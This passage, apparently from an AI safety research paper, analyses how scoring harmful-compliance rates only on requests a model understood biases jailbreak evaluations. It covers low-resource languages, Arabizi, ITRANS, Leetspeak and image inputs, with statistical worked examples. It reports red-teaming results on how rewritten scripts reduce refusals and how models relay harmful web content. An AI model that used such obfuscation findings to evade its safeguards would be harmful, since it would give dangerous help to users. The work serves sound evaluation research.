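A model can also give a harmful answer to a request it failed to summarise. Nawal and colleagues matched each probe result with the answer the same model gave after fetching the page. In the four languages with the least web text (Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole), excluding requests for copyrighted text, the small models answered harmfully on 71.0% of the requests they had summarised correctly and 53.7% of those they had failed to summarise. The fetched page was in English and already contained the harmful material, so a model could pass it on without understanding the request. A comprehension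 filter would discard every harmful answer to a request the model had failed to summarise.

The same study suggests a way to make response-based tests less circular. Nawal and colleagues had a judge separate refusals on safety grounds from "language deflection", where the model declines because of the language. In one experiment, the request was in English but the page and the required answer were in Igbo. Of the small models' non-harmful answers that the judge examined, 8.9% were safety refusals, 19.3% were language deflections and 69.6% were unusable as answers. Counting only safety refusals as evidence of understanding would be an improvement, but nobody checked these labels by hand, and stock refusals often give no reason.

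The result of this kind of test also depends on how the evaluator asks. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) had five models explain 53 Bangla insults and marked the explanations by hand. The models were right 89.06% of the time. This rose to 94.72% when the instructions told them to reason step by step, and fell to 76.23% when extra spaces broke up the words. With the extra spaces, the models also repeated the insults less often (68.68% of the time, down from 92.83%). Habib and colleagues attribute the drop to confusion over the text, but an evaluator could mistake it for caution.

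### Choosing the meaning from four options

Bin Safi used a multiple-choice test to check whether a model understood a request without giving it a way to refuse. He ran the test on six of the ten models, with 50 harmful requests in each of the three rewritten forms: Arabizi, ITRANS and Leetspeak (English with digits for some letters). This made 18 combinations of model and script. Each question gave the model a rewritten request, the name of its script, and four possible meanings in the ordinary script, labelled A to D. The letter to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its answer, so the model didn't have to write a response.

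Small models often choose an answer by its position. In an early version of the test, Gemma-3-1B picked B on only 2 of 180 questions, although the correct answers were spread evenly across the positions. Bin Safi therefore asked each question four times, with the correct meaning in a different position each time. Bin Safi also used the three requests that shared the most words with the correct one as the wrong options, so that models couldn't succeed by spotting one familiar word. Using these similar options lowered scores by only 2.8 points on average.

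A format check tested whether each model could answer such questions. It replaced the correct option with an exact copy of the text above it, and to pass, a model had to choose the copy more than 90% of the time. Six of the 18 combinations failed, including all three for Gemma-2-9B. When the wrong options were less similar, Gemma-2-9B passed the check and identified 93.5% to 97.0% of the meanings, so it probably failed earlier because it had trouble with the format. The 12 remaining combinations cover five models.

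Bin Safi counts a correct choice as recovery of the meaning. Recovery exceeded engagement in all 12 combinations, by 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points. Arabizi and ITRANS spell out the sounds of the original words, so a model could have matched those sounds to the options without knowing what the words mean. Bin Safi repeated the test for these two scripts with the options in English. The next table gives the results as percentages, with a dash for combinations that failed the format check.

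| Model | Arabizi: recovered, Arabic options | Arabizi: recovered, English options | Arabizi: engaged | ITRANS: recovered, Hindi options | ITRANS: recovered, English options | ITRANS: engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 56.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 68.5 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.5 | 63.0 | 10 | 95.0 | 75.5 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 63.0 | 16 | 97.5 | 70.5 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0 | 50.5 | 20 | 55.5 | 47.0 | 32 |
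| Gemma-3-4B | – | 56.0 | 32 | 80.5 | 61.5 | 44 |

With English options, the models still recovered the meanings of requests more often than they engaged with the requests, by 15.0 to 53.5 percentage points. In Leetspeak, the three Qwen models recovered 79.5% to 82.5% of the meanings and engaged with 16% to 22% of the requests.

These gaps include lucky guesses. A model that doesn't know the meaning of any request still gets a quarter of the questions right by chance, while its engagement rate can be zero. If a model either knows the meaning or guesses at random, the percentage of requests it knows is its score minus 25, divided by 0.75. This correction is not in the paper. It reduces the largest gap, Qwen3-4B on ITRANS, only from 80.5 to 79.3 points. But it cuts Llama-3.1-8B's gap on Arabizi from 22.0 points to 2.7, and with English options it eliminates that model's gap on ITRANS, where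 the model knows 29% of requests and engages with 32%. The evidence that models know the meaning of far more requests than they engage with is therefore strong for the Qwen models, mixed for Gemma-3-4B and weak for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Recovering a meaning and using it

Bin Safi also compared recovery and refusal for each request, counting a request as recovered only if the model chose correctly in at least three of the four positions. Random guessing would achieve this about 5% of the time. By this stricter rule, the models recovered 440 of 600 requests, or 73%, but engaged with only about 21%.

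The models refused 18.0% of the 440 requests whose meaning they recovered and 8.1% of the rest. Recovering the meaning roughly doubled the chance of a refusal, but the rate stayed far below the 84% to 99% that the same models refused in the ordinary scripts, so recovery alone was not enough to trigger a refusal. The 8.1% is less certain because it covers only 160 requests, 72 of them from Llama-3.1-8B.

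"The model understood" can therefore mean either that the model can identify the meaning when asked or that the meaning shapes its response. A person learning a language may pick the right translation from a list and still be unable to follow a conversation. The test provides help that an ordinary request does not, since it names the script, indicates that there is a meaning to find, and includes the right answer among the options.

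A score published as the rate among understood requests can vary greatly depending on which of these meanings it uses. Qwen3-4B gave one on-topic answer to the full set of 200 Arabizi requests and refused about ten. That one answer is about 9% of the requests it engaged with. The smaller test suggests that the model could identify the meaning of about three quarters of the 200, and the one answer would be less than 1% of those.

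The distinction also complicates the evidence for safety-by-failure. Malik and colleagues inferred from PALO's irrelevant responses that it did not understand harmful requests in Urdu, but they did not test whether it could identify the meaning when asked. If it could, a change in the prompt might make it act on that meaning, and its protection might be more fragile than they supposed. Bin Safi found that refusals often returned when a model first rewrote the request in its ordinary script.

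The valid recovery results come from only five models, all with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Bin Safi chose nearly all the analyses after seeing the data. Success on a multiple-choice question also does not prove that the model uses the same internal information when it refuses or complies with a request.

### Harmless requests as a control

Evaluators can also give the model harmless requests in the same language, script or format as the harmful ones. If it answers these well, the form of the request probably doesn't stop it from understanding the harmful ones. Choi and colleagues used this method to show that models that gave many irrelevant replies to attacks also struggled with everyday requests.

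Bin Safi found a similar pattern across the ten models. Those that engaged with more harmless Arabizi requests also refused more harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 0.99). This suggests that a model's ability to read the script limits how often it refuses. But refusals of harmless requests also count as engagement, so a model that refuses all unfamiliar text would score high on both measures. Counting only actual answers to the harmless requests would avoid this problem.

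The harmless task must also be one that the model cannot complete without understanding the request. Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with requests to summarise the page at the given address. The small models fetched the page for 93.7% of these harmless requests in Igbo and 92.2% of the harmful ones, even though they had recovered the goal of only 10.0% of the harmful Igbo requests in the probe. A web address in the message seems to have been enough to make them fetch the page, so success at this task is almost no evidence of comprehension.

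Even a well-designed control gives only an overall rate for each model and language. Because it does not show which harmful requests the model understood, an evaluator cannot use it as a filter, but can use it to detect a faulty one. For example, if a judge finds that a model understood 90% of harmful requests in a language, but the model answers only 40% of comparable harmless ones, refusals have probably inflated the 90% figure.

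### How errors in the test change the score

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful requests. The model understands 400, answers 100 of those harmfully and refuses the other 300. It gives no harmful answers to the 600 it misreads. The true rate of harmful answers among understood requests is 100 out of 400, or 25%. The table, which also uses invented numbers, shows what the evaluator would report with a perfect test of understanding and with three faulty ones.

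| Comprehension test | Requests kept | Harmful answers kept | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 400 | 100 | 25.0% |
| Misses 20% of understood requests and passes 10% of misread ones, at random | 380 | 80 | 21.1% |
| Counts every refusal as understanding, and the model refuses half of what it misreads | 700 | 100 | 14.3% |
| Rejects half the refusals of understood requests because they are too brief to show understanding | 250 | 100 | 40.0% |

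The circular rule makes the model look safer than it is, because it adds refusals of misread requests to the denominator. A judge that requires proof of understanding makes the model look less safe than it is. It keeps harmful answers, which show that the model understood the request, but excludes short refusals because they lack that evidence.

Even random errors do more damage when comprehension is low. Let *p* be the share of requests the model understands, *r* the true rate of harmful compliance among them, *s* the share of understood requests that pass the test, and *f* the share of misread requests that pass. If misread requests never produce harmful answers and the test's errors have nothing to do with the response, then

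reported rate = *p* × *s* × *r* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

With *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.25, this gives the 21.1% in the table. If the model understands only 10% of requests in another language, as the small models did in Igbo, and the other values stay the same, the reported rate falls to 11.8%. The model is just as likely to give a harmful answer to a request it understands, but the reported rate is lower because the model misread more than half of the requests that pass the test.

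The test may also make more errors where comprehension is low. Bin Safi had a second judge model label a sample of the responses. The two judges' labels for whether the model had engaged matched on 99.1% of responses for English requests and 95.0% for Arabic, but only 76.7% for Arabizi and 75.4% for ITRANS.

A yes-or-no label is a problem even when the judge applies it perfectly, because a model can partly understand a request. For example, it may understand that a request is about a neighbour's dog and its food but miss that the user wants to poison the dog. Partial understanding could be especially dangerous if the model understands enough to help but not enough to see a reason to refuse. It could also be harmless if the model missed something essential to the answer.

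The cut-off for understanding can change the score considerably, even when every request is labelled correctly. Suppose that of the 400 understood requests in the example, the model fully understands 200 and gets only the general topic of the other 200. It answers 20 of the first group and 80 of the second harmfully. An evaluator who accepts general understanding reports a harmful response rate of 25% (100 of 400), and one who requires full understanding reports 10% (20 of 200).

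Published tests set different thresholds for understanding. The judge that Nawal and colleagues used accepted softened summaries, so a model could pass without showing that it had noticed the harm. Even in English, the small models labelled as harmful only 67.0% of the requests they had summarised correctly. They may have only partly understood the rest, or they may have a poor sense of what counts as harmful, and a yes-or-no comprehension label cannot separate the two. An evaluator who grades comprehension on a scale can report the rate at several cut-offs to show how much it depends on the cut-off.

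## How does keeping only understood requests change one model's score?

Even with a perfect test of comprehension, the comprehension-conditioned rate is usually higher than the overall rate because it has a smaller denominator. We call this difference the arithmetic gap, and it is not a bias. The conditioned rate can also differ from the full-comprehension rate, because the requests a model understands may be unlike the ones it misreads. This second difference, which we call the selection gap, is a selection bias. It matters whenever someone uses the conditioned rate to predict what the model would do if it understood every request.

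### The arithmetic gap

If a model can give harmful content only when it understands the request, every harmful answer comes from an understood request. The overall rate is then the share of requests the model understands multiplied by the conditioned rate:

P(H=1) = P(C=1) × P(H=1 | C=1).

The conditioned rate is the overall rate divided by P(C=1), the share of requests the model understood. Since that share is at most 1, the conditioned rate is never below the overall rate. If a model understands only 5% of requests, its conditioned rate is 20 times its overall rate. This increase would appear even if the model were equally likely to comply with every request it understood, so it is not evidence of bias.

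The formula needs another term when a model can do harm without understanding the request:

P(H=1) = P(C=1) × P(H=1 | C=1) + P(C=0) × P(H=1 | C=0).

In the experiment by Nawal and colleagues, small models could answer harmfully without understanding the request, by passing on harmful material from a web page. They answered harmfully on 71.0% of the requests they had summarised correctly and 53.7% of the others. If they had summarised half of the requests correctly, their overall rate of harmful answers would have been about 62%, and keeping only the correctly summarised requests would have raised it by about 9 points. If misread requests never led to harmful answers, keeping only that half would have doubled the rate. Keeping only understood requests lowers the rate only if misread requests lead to harmful answers more often than understood ones do.

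The effect on refusal rates is less predictable, because a model can refuse text it cannot read. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested models on harmful and harmless requests in several encodings. In two of the encodings, the models could decode none of the requests but refused nearly all of them. A comprehension filter would leave nothing to score in those two encodings. When a model understands only some of the requests, the filter can raise or lower its refusal rate, depending on whether the model refuses understood or misread requests more often.

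### The selection gap

The conditioned rate equals the full-comprehension rate only under certain conditions, which a short derivation makes clear.

For each request x in the test set, let p(x) be the chance that the model understands it, and h(x) the chance that the model gives harmful content once it does. Suppose that nothing else links the two: for any one request, whether the model understands it on a particular run has no bearing on whether it would comply if it understood. The chance that the model both understands request x and answers it harmfully is then p(x) × h(x). Writing E for the average over all requests in the set,

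conditioned rate = E[p × h] / E[p]

full-comprehension rate = E[h].

Subtracting the second from the first gives

selection gap = (E[p × h] − E[p] × E[h]) / E[p] = Cov(h, p) / E[p].

The covariance Cov(h, p) is positive if the model is more likely to comply with the requests it is more likely to understand, and the conditioned rate then overestimates the full-comprehension rate. If the model is more likely to refuse those requests, the covariance is negative and the conditioned rate is an underestimate.

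In an invented example, a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. Half are easy to understand (p = 0.9), and the model complies with a tenth of those it understands (h = 0.1). The other half are hard to understand (p = 0.2), and the model complies with half of those it understands (h = 0.5).

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the test | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
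| Understood | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Harmful answers | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| Harmful answers if the model understood everything | 50 | 250 | 300 |

The overall rate is 95 out of 1,000, or 9.5%. The conditioned rate is 95 out of 550, or 17.3%, and the full-comprehension rate is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%, so the selection gap is −12.7 percentage points. The formula gives the same gap. The average of p is 0.55, the average of h is 0.30, and the average of their product is 0.095, so the covariance is 0.095 − (0.55 × 0.30) = −0.07. Dividing by 0.55 gives −0.127.

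The conditioned rate is too low because it mostly reflects the easy requests, which make up half of the test but 82% of the requests the model understood. If the developer fixed the comprehension problem without changing anything else, harmful answers would rise from 9.5% to 30% of requests. An evaluator who used the conditioned rate as a forecast would have expected 17.3%.

The conditioned rate can also be higher than the full-comprehension rate. If the model complied with half of the easy requests it understood and a tenth of the hard ones, the full-comprehension rate would still be 30%, but the conditioned rate would be 42.7%. Dropping misread requests can therefore either overstate or understate how often the model would comply if it understood every request.

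### When the gap is zero, and how large it can be

The selection gap disappears if the model is equally likely to understand every request, even if that chance is low. For example, a fault that ruined nine out of ten recordings at random would leave the conditioned rate correct on average, though less precise. The gap also disappears if the model is equally likely to comply with every request it understands. In the extreme case, a model with no safeguards complies with all of them. Finally, the gap disappears if both chances vary from request to request but are uncorrelated.

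Low comprehension is therefore not a bias in itself, but it leaves more room for one. Another way to write the selection gap makes this visible:

selection gap = share misread × (rate among understood requests − rate that misread requests would have if understood).

In the example, the model misread 450 requests and would have answered 205 of them harmfully, or 45.6%. The gap is 0.45 × (17.3% − 45.6%), which is again −12.7 points. If the model had misread only 2% of the requests, the gap could not have exceeded 2 points in either direction.

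The evaluator can't observe how the model would have treated the requests it misread, but it would have complied with somewhere between none and all of them. If a model can give harmful help only when it understands the request, its rate of harmful help under full comprehension must lie between the overall rate and the overall rate plus the share misread. This range is very wide for Param2-17B, one of the Indian models that Choi and colleagues tested, which gave harmful help on 24.2% of attacks and irrelevant or incoherent replies to 72.7%. If all those replies came from misunderstanding, its full-comprehension rate could be anywhere from 24.2% to 96.9%. Leaving those replies out gives a rate of 88.6%, which is near the top of this range, so as an estimate of the full-comprehension rate it could be far too high but only slightly too low. These limits are a new calculation from the published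 shares.

The formula with p and h assumed that nothing else links comprehension and compliance. There is a more general version that does not need this assumption. Let W equal 1 if the model would comply with a request on a given run if it understood it, and 0 otherwise. Then

selection gap = Cov(W, C) / P(C=1).

Some of this covariance can come from differences between runs of the same request. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and longer reasoning makes it more likely both to decipher a request and to notice the harm. It would then be more likely to refuse in the runs where it understands the request. If the model always gives the same response to the same request, the covariance comes only from differences between requests.

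### Looking for the gap in real results

Models understood almost all of the ordinary Arabic requests in Bin Safi's tests, so a model's behaviour in Arabic might serve as an estimate of what it would do in Arabizi if it understood everything. Results for two of the models show when this might work. The calculations below are not in the paper, and they use engagement as a rough substitute for comprehension and on-topic answers as a rough substitute for harmful ones.

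Gemma-3-27B engaged with 88.5% of the Arabizi requests and gave on-topic answers to 14.0%, so its conditioned rate is 15.8%. Its full-comprehension rate must be between 14.0% and 25.5%. In Arabic, it refused 97% of the same requests, which leaves at most about 3% for on-topic answers, far below the 14.0% minimum for Arabizi. The Arabic rate is therefore a poor estimate of this model's full-comprehension rate in Arabizi, and the script seems to affect its willingness to answer as well as its comprehension.

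Llama-3.1-8B engaged with only about 21% of the Arabizi requests. It refused 11.5% of the full set and gave on-topic answers to about 9.5%, so its conditioned rate, the share of engaged requests that it answered, is about 45%. Its full-comprehension rate, the share it would answer if it understood every request, could be anywhere from about 9.5% to about 88%. The model refused 91% of the requests in Arabic. If it would treat Arabizi requests roughly the same way once it understood them, the full-comprehension rate would be near the bottom of that range, and the conditioned rate would be about 35 points too high. If the script weakens its safeguards, as it seems to do for Gemma-3-27B, the conditioned rate could be about right or even too low.

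Refusals of the rewritten requests do not settle the question either. Models refused more often when they could identify a request's meaning in the multiple-choice test, and not only because some models were better at both tasks. When Bin Safi compared requests within each combination of model and script, the odds of a refusal were still about 2.4 times as high for requests whose meaning the model had identified. But a model may have failed to refuse the other requests because it didn't understand them. To estimate the selection gap, an evaluator needs to know how the model would have responded to those requests if it had understood them.

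### Causes of comprehension that also affect refusal

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the diagram for the easy and hard requests, one arrow runs from the features of the request to comprehension, and another from comprehension to harmful compliance, because the model must understand a request before it can help. A third runs directly from the features of the request to harmful compliance, because some requests are more likely than others to get past the safeguards. The selection gap comes from features that directly affect both comprehension and harmful compliance.

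Technical vocabulary is a plausible example. A model may misread many technical requests in a language it handles poorly. If its safety training included few technical requests, it may also comply with many of those it does understand. The conditioned rate is then too low, as in the invented example. But if the model has learned to associate technical vocabulary with weapons, it may refuse technical requests more often than other requests, and the conditioned rate would be too high. The direction of the gap therefore can't be predicted just from knowing that a feature makes requests harder to understand.

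Aloufi and colleagues' results for the audio model Phi-4 fit the first pattern. The comprehension filter removed some requests on controversial topics, which the model seldom refused, but seems to have kept all those about terrorism, most of which it refused. If the requests Phi-4 misread were like the others on the same topic, leaving them out made the model look slightly safer. However, the judge's circular rule for refusals could have produced the same pattern.

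Restricting a score to understood requests can also create misleading patterns within it. Elwert and Winship (2014) explain this with the idea of a collider, a variable that two others cause. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can make its causes appear related when they are not. Berkson (1946) gives the classic example in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Two diseases that are unrelated in the general population can be related among hospital patients, because either disease can put a person in hospital.

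Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, illustrate selection bias with an example in which a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease. In the whole population, people with and without the variant are equally likely to smoke. But if researchers study only people with heart disease, they will find that smoking is more common among patients without the variant, even though neither factor affects the other. Those patients must have become ill for some other reason, and smoking may be that reason.

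Comprehension can act as a collider in the same way. In the next invented example, the evaluator has translated 1,000 harmful requests. Half are worded plainly and half technically, and half of each group are translated well and the rest poorly. The model understands every request except the technically worded ones with a poor translation. When it understands a request, only the quality of the translation affects whether it complies. It complies with 10% of the well-translated requests and 40% of the poorly translated ones, perhaps because a poor translation obscures the words that would have prompted a refusal.

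| Wording | Translation | Requests | Understood | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Good | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Plain | Poor | 250 | 250 | 100 |
| Technical | Good | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Technical | Poor | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Among understood requests, the rate of harmful compliance is 25% for plain wording (125 of 500) and 10% for technical wording (25 of 250). An evaluator might conclude that the model guards technical subjects more carefully. But wording has no effect on compliance in this example, and both rates would be 25% if the model understood everything. The technical requests look safer because the only ones left in the count are those with a good translation. In the diagram, the path is

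wording → comprehension ← translation quality → harmful compliance.

This path carries no association until the evaluator keeps only the understood requests. The 10% and 25% accurately describe those requests, but they are not evidence about the effect of wording, even for those requests. In *Collider stratification bias II*, Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) make the same point about collider bias in general, that the resulting estimates do not reflect a causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced them.

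The score for the whole set is also off in this example. It is 20% among understood requests (150 of 750) but would be 25% with full comprehension. This error arises because translation quality affects both comprehension and compliance, and it does not depend on the collider path from wording. A shared cause like this is enough to create a gap in a single score. Colliders matter when an evaluator compares groups of understood requests, such as different topics, or compares models or input formats. Epidemiologists use "selection bias" for both problems. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes the older, descriptive meaning of an unrepresentative sample from the narrower causal meaning, which involves a collider.

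Using an imperfect measure of comprehension does not avoid collider bias. Hernán and colleagues add to their example a medicine that doctors prescribe for heart disease. Studying only people who take it also creates a false link between the gene variant and smoking. A judge's comprehension label is similar, because it is a consequence of comprehension just as taking the medicine is a consequence of heart disease. If the judge also counts every refusal as understanding, the diagram needs another arrow, from refusal to the label.

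### Why a larger test does not help

A larger test reduces random error but not selection bias. In the example with easy and hard requests, the model understood 550 of 1,000 requests, and a 95% confidence interval for the conditioned rate would run from about 14.1% to 20.4%. With 100,000 requests of the same kinds, the interval would narrow to about 17.0% to 17.6%. Neither interval contains the full-comprehension rate of 30%, so the larger test could make an evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

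Hernán and colleagues distinguish associations that arise by chance from those that come from the causal structure. Only chance associations shrink as the sample grows. In the example, the model is just as likely to misread hard requests in a larger sample, so they stay underrepresented among the requests it understood.

As the amount of data grows, the share of harmful answers among understood requests approaches the comprehension-conditioned rate, which makes it a consistent estimator of that rate. It is a consistent estimator of the full-comprehension rate only if the selection gap is zero.

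### A precedent from tests of reasoning

The closest worked-out precedent concerns a different kind of test, which checks whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and it is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Some analyses include only questions that the model answered correctly. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) studied how this restriction changes the result.

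Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Each model attempted the original problem and, separately, a version with one intermediate value changed. A program computed the correct answer to both. Let C equal 1 if the model solved the original problem correctly, and A equal 1 if it gave the correct new answer to the edited one. The average of A is the faithfulness score. A model that repeated its old answer would fail the edited problem.

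Pan and Pan showed that the score among correctly solved problems differs from the score among all problems by exactly

Cov(A, C) / P(C=1).

The score among correct answers is E[A × C] / E[C], where E[C] = P(C=1). Subtracting E[A] gives Cov(A, C) / P(C=1). This formula holds for any set of results and requires no causal assumptions. It is the selection gap formula with A in place of W.

Their main run tested the model GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems:

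| | Edited problem correct | Edited problem wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem correct | 299 | 216 | 515 |
| Original problem wrong | 208 | 277 | 485 |
| Total | 507 | 493 | 1,000 |

The model's faithfulness score is 50.7% over all problems and 58.1% (299 out of 515) over the problems it first solved correctly. Keeping only those problems therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Pan and Pan counted missing and unreadable responses to the edited problems as failures, but leaving them out reduced the gap only to 7.1 points.

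Three other models that made mistakes on the original problems also had positive gaps, of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the intervals for the two smallest gaps included zero. Two other models solved every original problem, so the filter removed nothing and their gaps had to be zero.

### Difficulty and shortcuts

Pan and Pan built a causal model with seven variables to explain such gaps. The variables are the two outcomes, the random choice to edit a problem, the problem's difficulty, whether the written reasoning is correct, whether the AI model relies on that reasoning, and whether it has a shortcut to the answer. A gap can arise in two ways in this causal model.

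First, keeping only correct answers can raise the score by selecting easier problems. This happens if hard problems make a model less likely to solve both the original and the edited version. To estimate the size of this effect, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of steps they could edit. For problems with one editable step, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and 92.2% of the edited versions. For those with seven, it solved 42% of the originals and 32.0% of the edited versions.

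Differences between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap (interval 26.8% to 69.1%), or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 points came from differences among problems with the same number of steps, and their cause is unknown. The 42.8% is not an estimate of the causal effect of difficulty, which the number of steps measures imperfectly. GLM-5.3 solved fewer of the original problems with eleven steps than with seven, but more of the edited ones (55.3%).

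Keeping only understood requests can also change the score through a collider, in this case a correct answer to the original problem. Each problem came with a stated value that was often, but not always, the correct answer, so a model could get the original problem right by reasoning or by copying that value. Among correct answers, those that did not depend on the reasoning would be more likely to have come from copying, just as heart patients without the gene variant are more likely to smoke. Copying would fail on the edited problem, because the stated value stayed the same.

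Pan and Pan detected no copying in the main runs, so they do not attribute the gap to copying, but they can't rule it out. Their detector counted copying only when the model mentioned the stated value or gave a wrong stated value as its answer. It would therefore miss a model that copied a correct value without mentioning it, and 72% of the stated values were correct. In a separate run with wording that encouraged copying, GLM-5.3 copied the value on 5 of 50 problems.

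A simplified version of their causal model assumes that an AI model gets the edited problem right only if it relies on its reasoning. This version predicted a gap of 47.7 points for GLM-5.3. The observed gap was less than a sixth of that. The covariance formula remains exact, but plausible causal assumptions can give a poor estimate of a gap's size.

### What carries over to safety scores

The formula also applies to safety scores, as does the idea that difficulty can affect both selection and outcome, but the size and direction of the gap do not carry over. Pan and Pan tested arithmetic, where a problem that is hard to solve in one version is often hard in the other. There is no equally obvious reason for a model to comply more readily with harmful requests that it understands easily.

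A more important difference is that Pan and Pan could observe the outcome for every problem. A model that gets the original problem wrong can still get the edited one right, as GLM-5.3 did 208 times, so they could calculate the unrestricted score and measure how much the filter changed it. They advise using all responses whenever the outcome is observable for each one.

That advice does not solve the problem for safety scores. When a model misreads a harmful request, the evaluator can record that it gave no harmful content (H = 0), but not whether it would have complied if it had understood (W). Scoring all the responses gives only the overall rate. Putting H into Pan and Pan's formula in place of A gives the arithmetic gap, which can never be negative if harm requires comprehension. In the example with easy and hard requests, the arithmetic gap is +7.8 points (17.3% − 9.5%). The selection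 gap is −12.7 points, but the evaluator could not detect it from the recorded outcomes.

An evaluator could try to correct for the selection by giving more weight to the kinds of requests that the model often misreads. In the same example, the rates among understood requests are 10% for easy ones and 50% for hard ones, so giving each group half the weight produces the correct 30%. The correction is exact because the requests within each group are all alike. Pan and Pan tried a similar correction, weighting the correctly solved problems by the number of steps, and it removed only 23% to 34% of the gap. They could measure what remained because they had the score for all problems, which a safety evaluator with only the original responses lacks.

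## Why can models or input formats be misranked when each is scored on what it understood?

People often use safety scores to rank models for deployment, or to rank typed against spoken requests to the same model. If each score covers only the requests the model understood in that condition, the two scores can describe different sets of requests. Each score has its own selection gap, and the gaps may not cancel. The ranking can then be wrong even if the judge labelled every response correctly.

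### Equally willing models with different scores

Model B is the model from the earlier example, which understood 90% of the 500 easy requests and 20% of the 500 hard ones. Model A understands all 1,000 requests and responds to each as B would if B understood it. Model C understands as much as B but is more likely to comply with both kinds of request.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
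| Easy requests understood | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Hard requests understood | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Compliance with understood easy requests | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Compliance with understood hard requests | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Understood requests | 1,000 | 550 | 550 |
| Harmful answers | 300 | 95 | 150 |
| Overall rate | 30.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |
| Comprehension-conditioned rate | 30.0% | 17.3% | 27.3% |
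| Full-comprehension rate | 30.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |

A and B are equally willing to comply with a given request once they understand it, but their compliance rates on the requests each understood are 30% and 17.3%. The rates differ because most of the requests B understood are easy ones, which both models usually refuse, while half of those A understood are hard. Leaving out misread requests narrows the gap between the models' overall rates but doesn't close it.

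The comparison between A and C is more misleading, because C is more willing than A to comply with both easy and hard requests, yet its conditioned rate is lower. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses in the total because the groups are weighted differently for each model.

Comparing B with C avoids this problem because they understand the same proportions of each kind of request. Their conditioned rates differ by 10 points, as do their rates on each kind. Models can be misranked when they differ in what they understand.

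Conditioned scores do not always favour the model that understands less. If the compliance rates for easy and hard requests were swapped, B would score 42.7% and A would still score 30%.

Bayes' rule shows when a ranking reverses. Let *r* be a model's full-comprehension rate, so that its odds of complying are *r* / (1 − *r*). Let *k* be the share it understands of the requests it would comply with, divided by the share it understands of the requests it would not. Then

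odds of the conditioned rate = *k* × odds of the full-comprehension rate.

Model A understands every request, so its *k* is 1. Model C understands 150 of the 400 requests it would comply with (37.5%) and 400 of the other 600 (66.7%), so its *k* is 37.5 / 66.7, or about 0.56. C's true odds of complying are 1.56 times A's, but scoring C only on the requests it understood divides its odds by 1.78, which puts C below A.

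This adapts a condition that Pan and Pan derived for tests of reasoning. In their simulated example, one model is less faithful to its written reasoning than another over all problems (0.450 against 0.700) but scores higher when each is scored only on the problems it solved (0.504 against 0.308). Their results from real models contain only a weak example. When they keep only correctly solved problems, deepseek-v4-pro falls from first to third of four models, but the top three scores are then within 0.7 percentage points of each other.

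### Comprehension as an effect of the condition

Researchers randomise a trial to make its groups alike at the start. If they later drop patients because of something the treatment can change, the remaining groups may no longer be alike. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable. A safety comparison can start with exactly the same requests for each model or input format, but if each is scored only on the requests that were understood, the scores may cover different requests.

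Scoring only the requests a model understood can exclude most of a test set. The small models that Nawal and colleagues tested could summarise 99.2% of harmful requests in English and 10.0% in Igbo. Comparing scores limited to understood requests would therefore compare nearly the whole English list with a tenth of the Igbo one.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) treat this restriction with suitable caution in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They divided harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and a harmful action, then translated one or the other into Spanish or Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was translated than when the action was. This held for both languages.

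Zhou and colleagues then asked the model, in a separate run, what each mixed prompt meant. It recovered both parts of 70.4% of the prompts. Among requests that it had understood in both versions, the difference was 4.6 points for Spanish (95% interval 0.8 to 9.0) and 6.0 for Chinese (1.6 to 10.9). They report these figures only as a check, because the choice of which part to translate affects comprehension, so the restricted figures describe a different population. The restriction made little difference here, since both intervals include the original 5.3. It is also milder than scoring each version on the requests understood in that version, because it compares the same requests in both.

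Pan and colleagues use the stronger restriction to rank eleven models and 24 input formats. For each input, they asked the model a harmless question about what it perceived, and five judge models compared its description with the original content. Asking a harmless question keeps refusals out of the comprehension test, but the models and formats can still be scored on different requests. The results tables also list conditional rates without the number of understood inputs behind each.

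The problem also affects the consistency score, which falls as a model's safety scores vary more across the 24 formats. If a model understands mostly mild requests in one format and mostly severe ones in another, it can look inconsistent even if the format doesn't change how it treats a request it understands.

Some of the reported differences are too large to dismiss as selection bias. Among requests it understood, MiniCPM-o-2.6 answered harmfully 15.62% of the time when they were in text and 62.32% when the harmful words were printed in an image. Suppose it understood every text request and, had it understood all the image requests, would have refused the ones it misread. Its harmful rate with full comprehension would still be higher for images than for text unless it had understood only about a quarter of the images (15.62 divided by 62.32). That calculation is not in the paper. The ranking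 of gemini-3-flash (3.87%) and VITA-1.5 (5.06%) on inputs in a single medium is much more fragile, because a small difference in which inputs they understood could reverse it.

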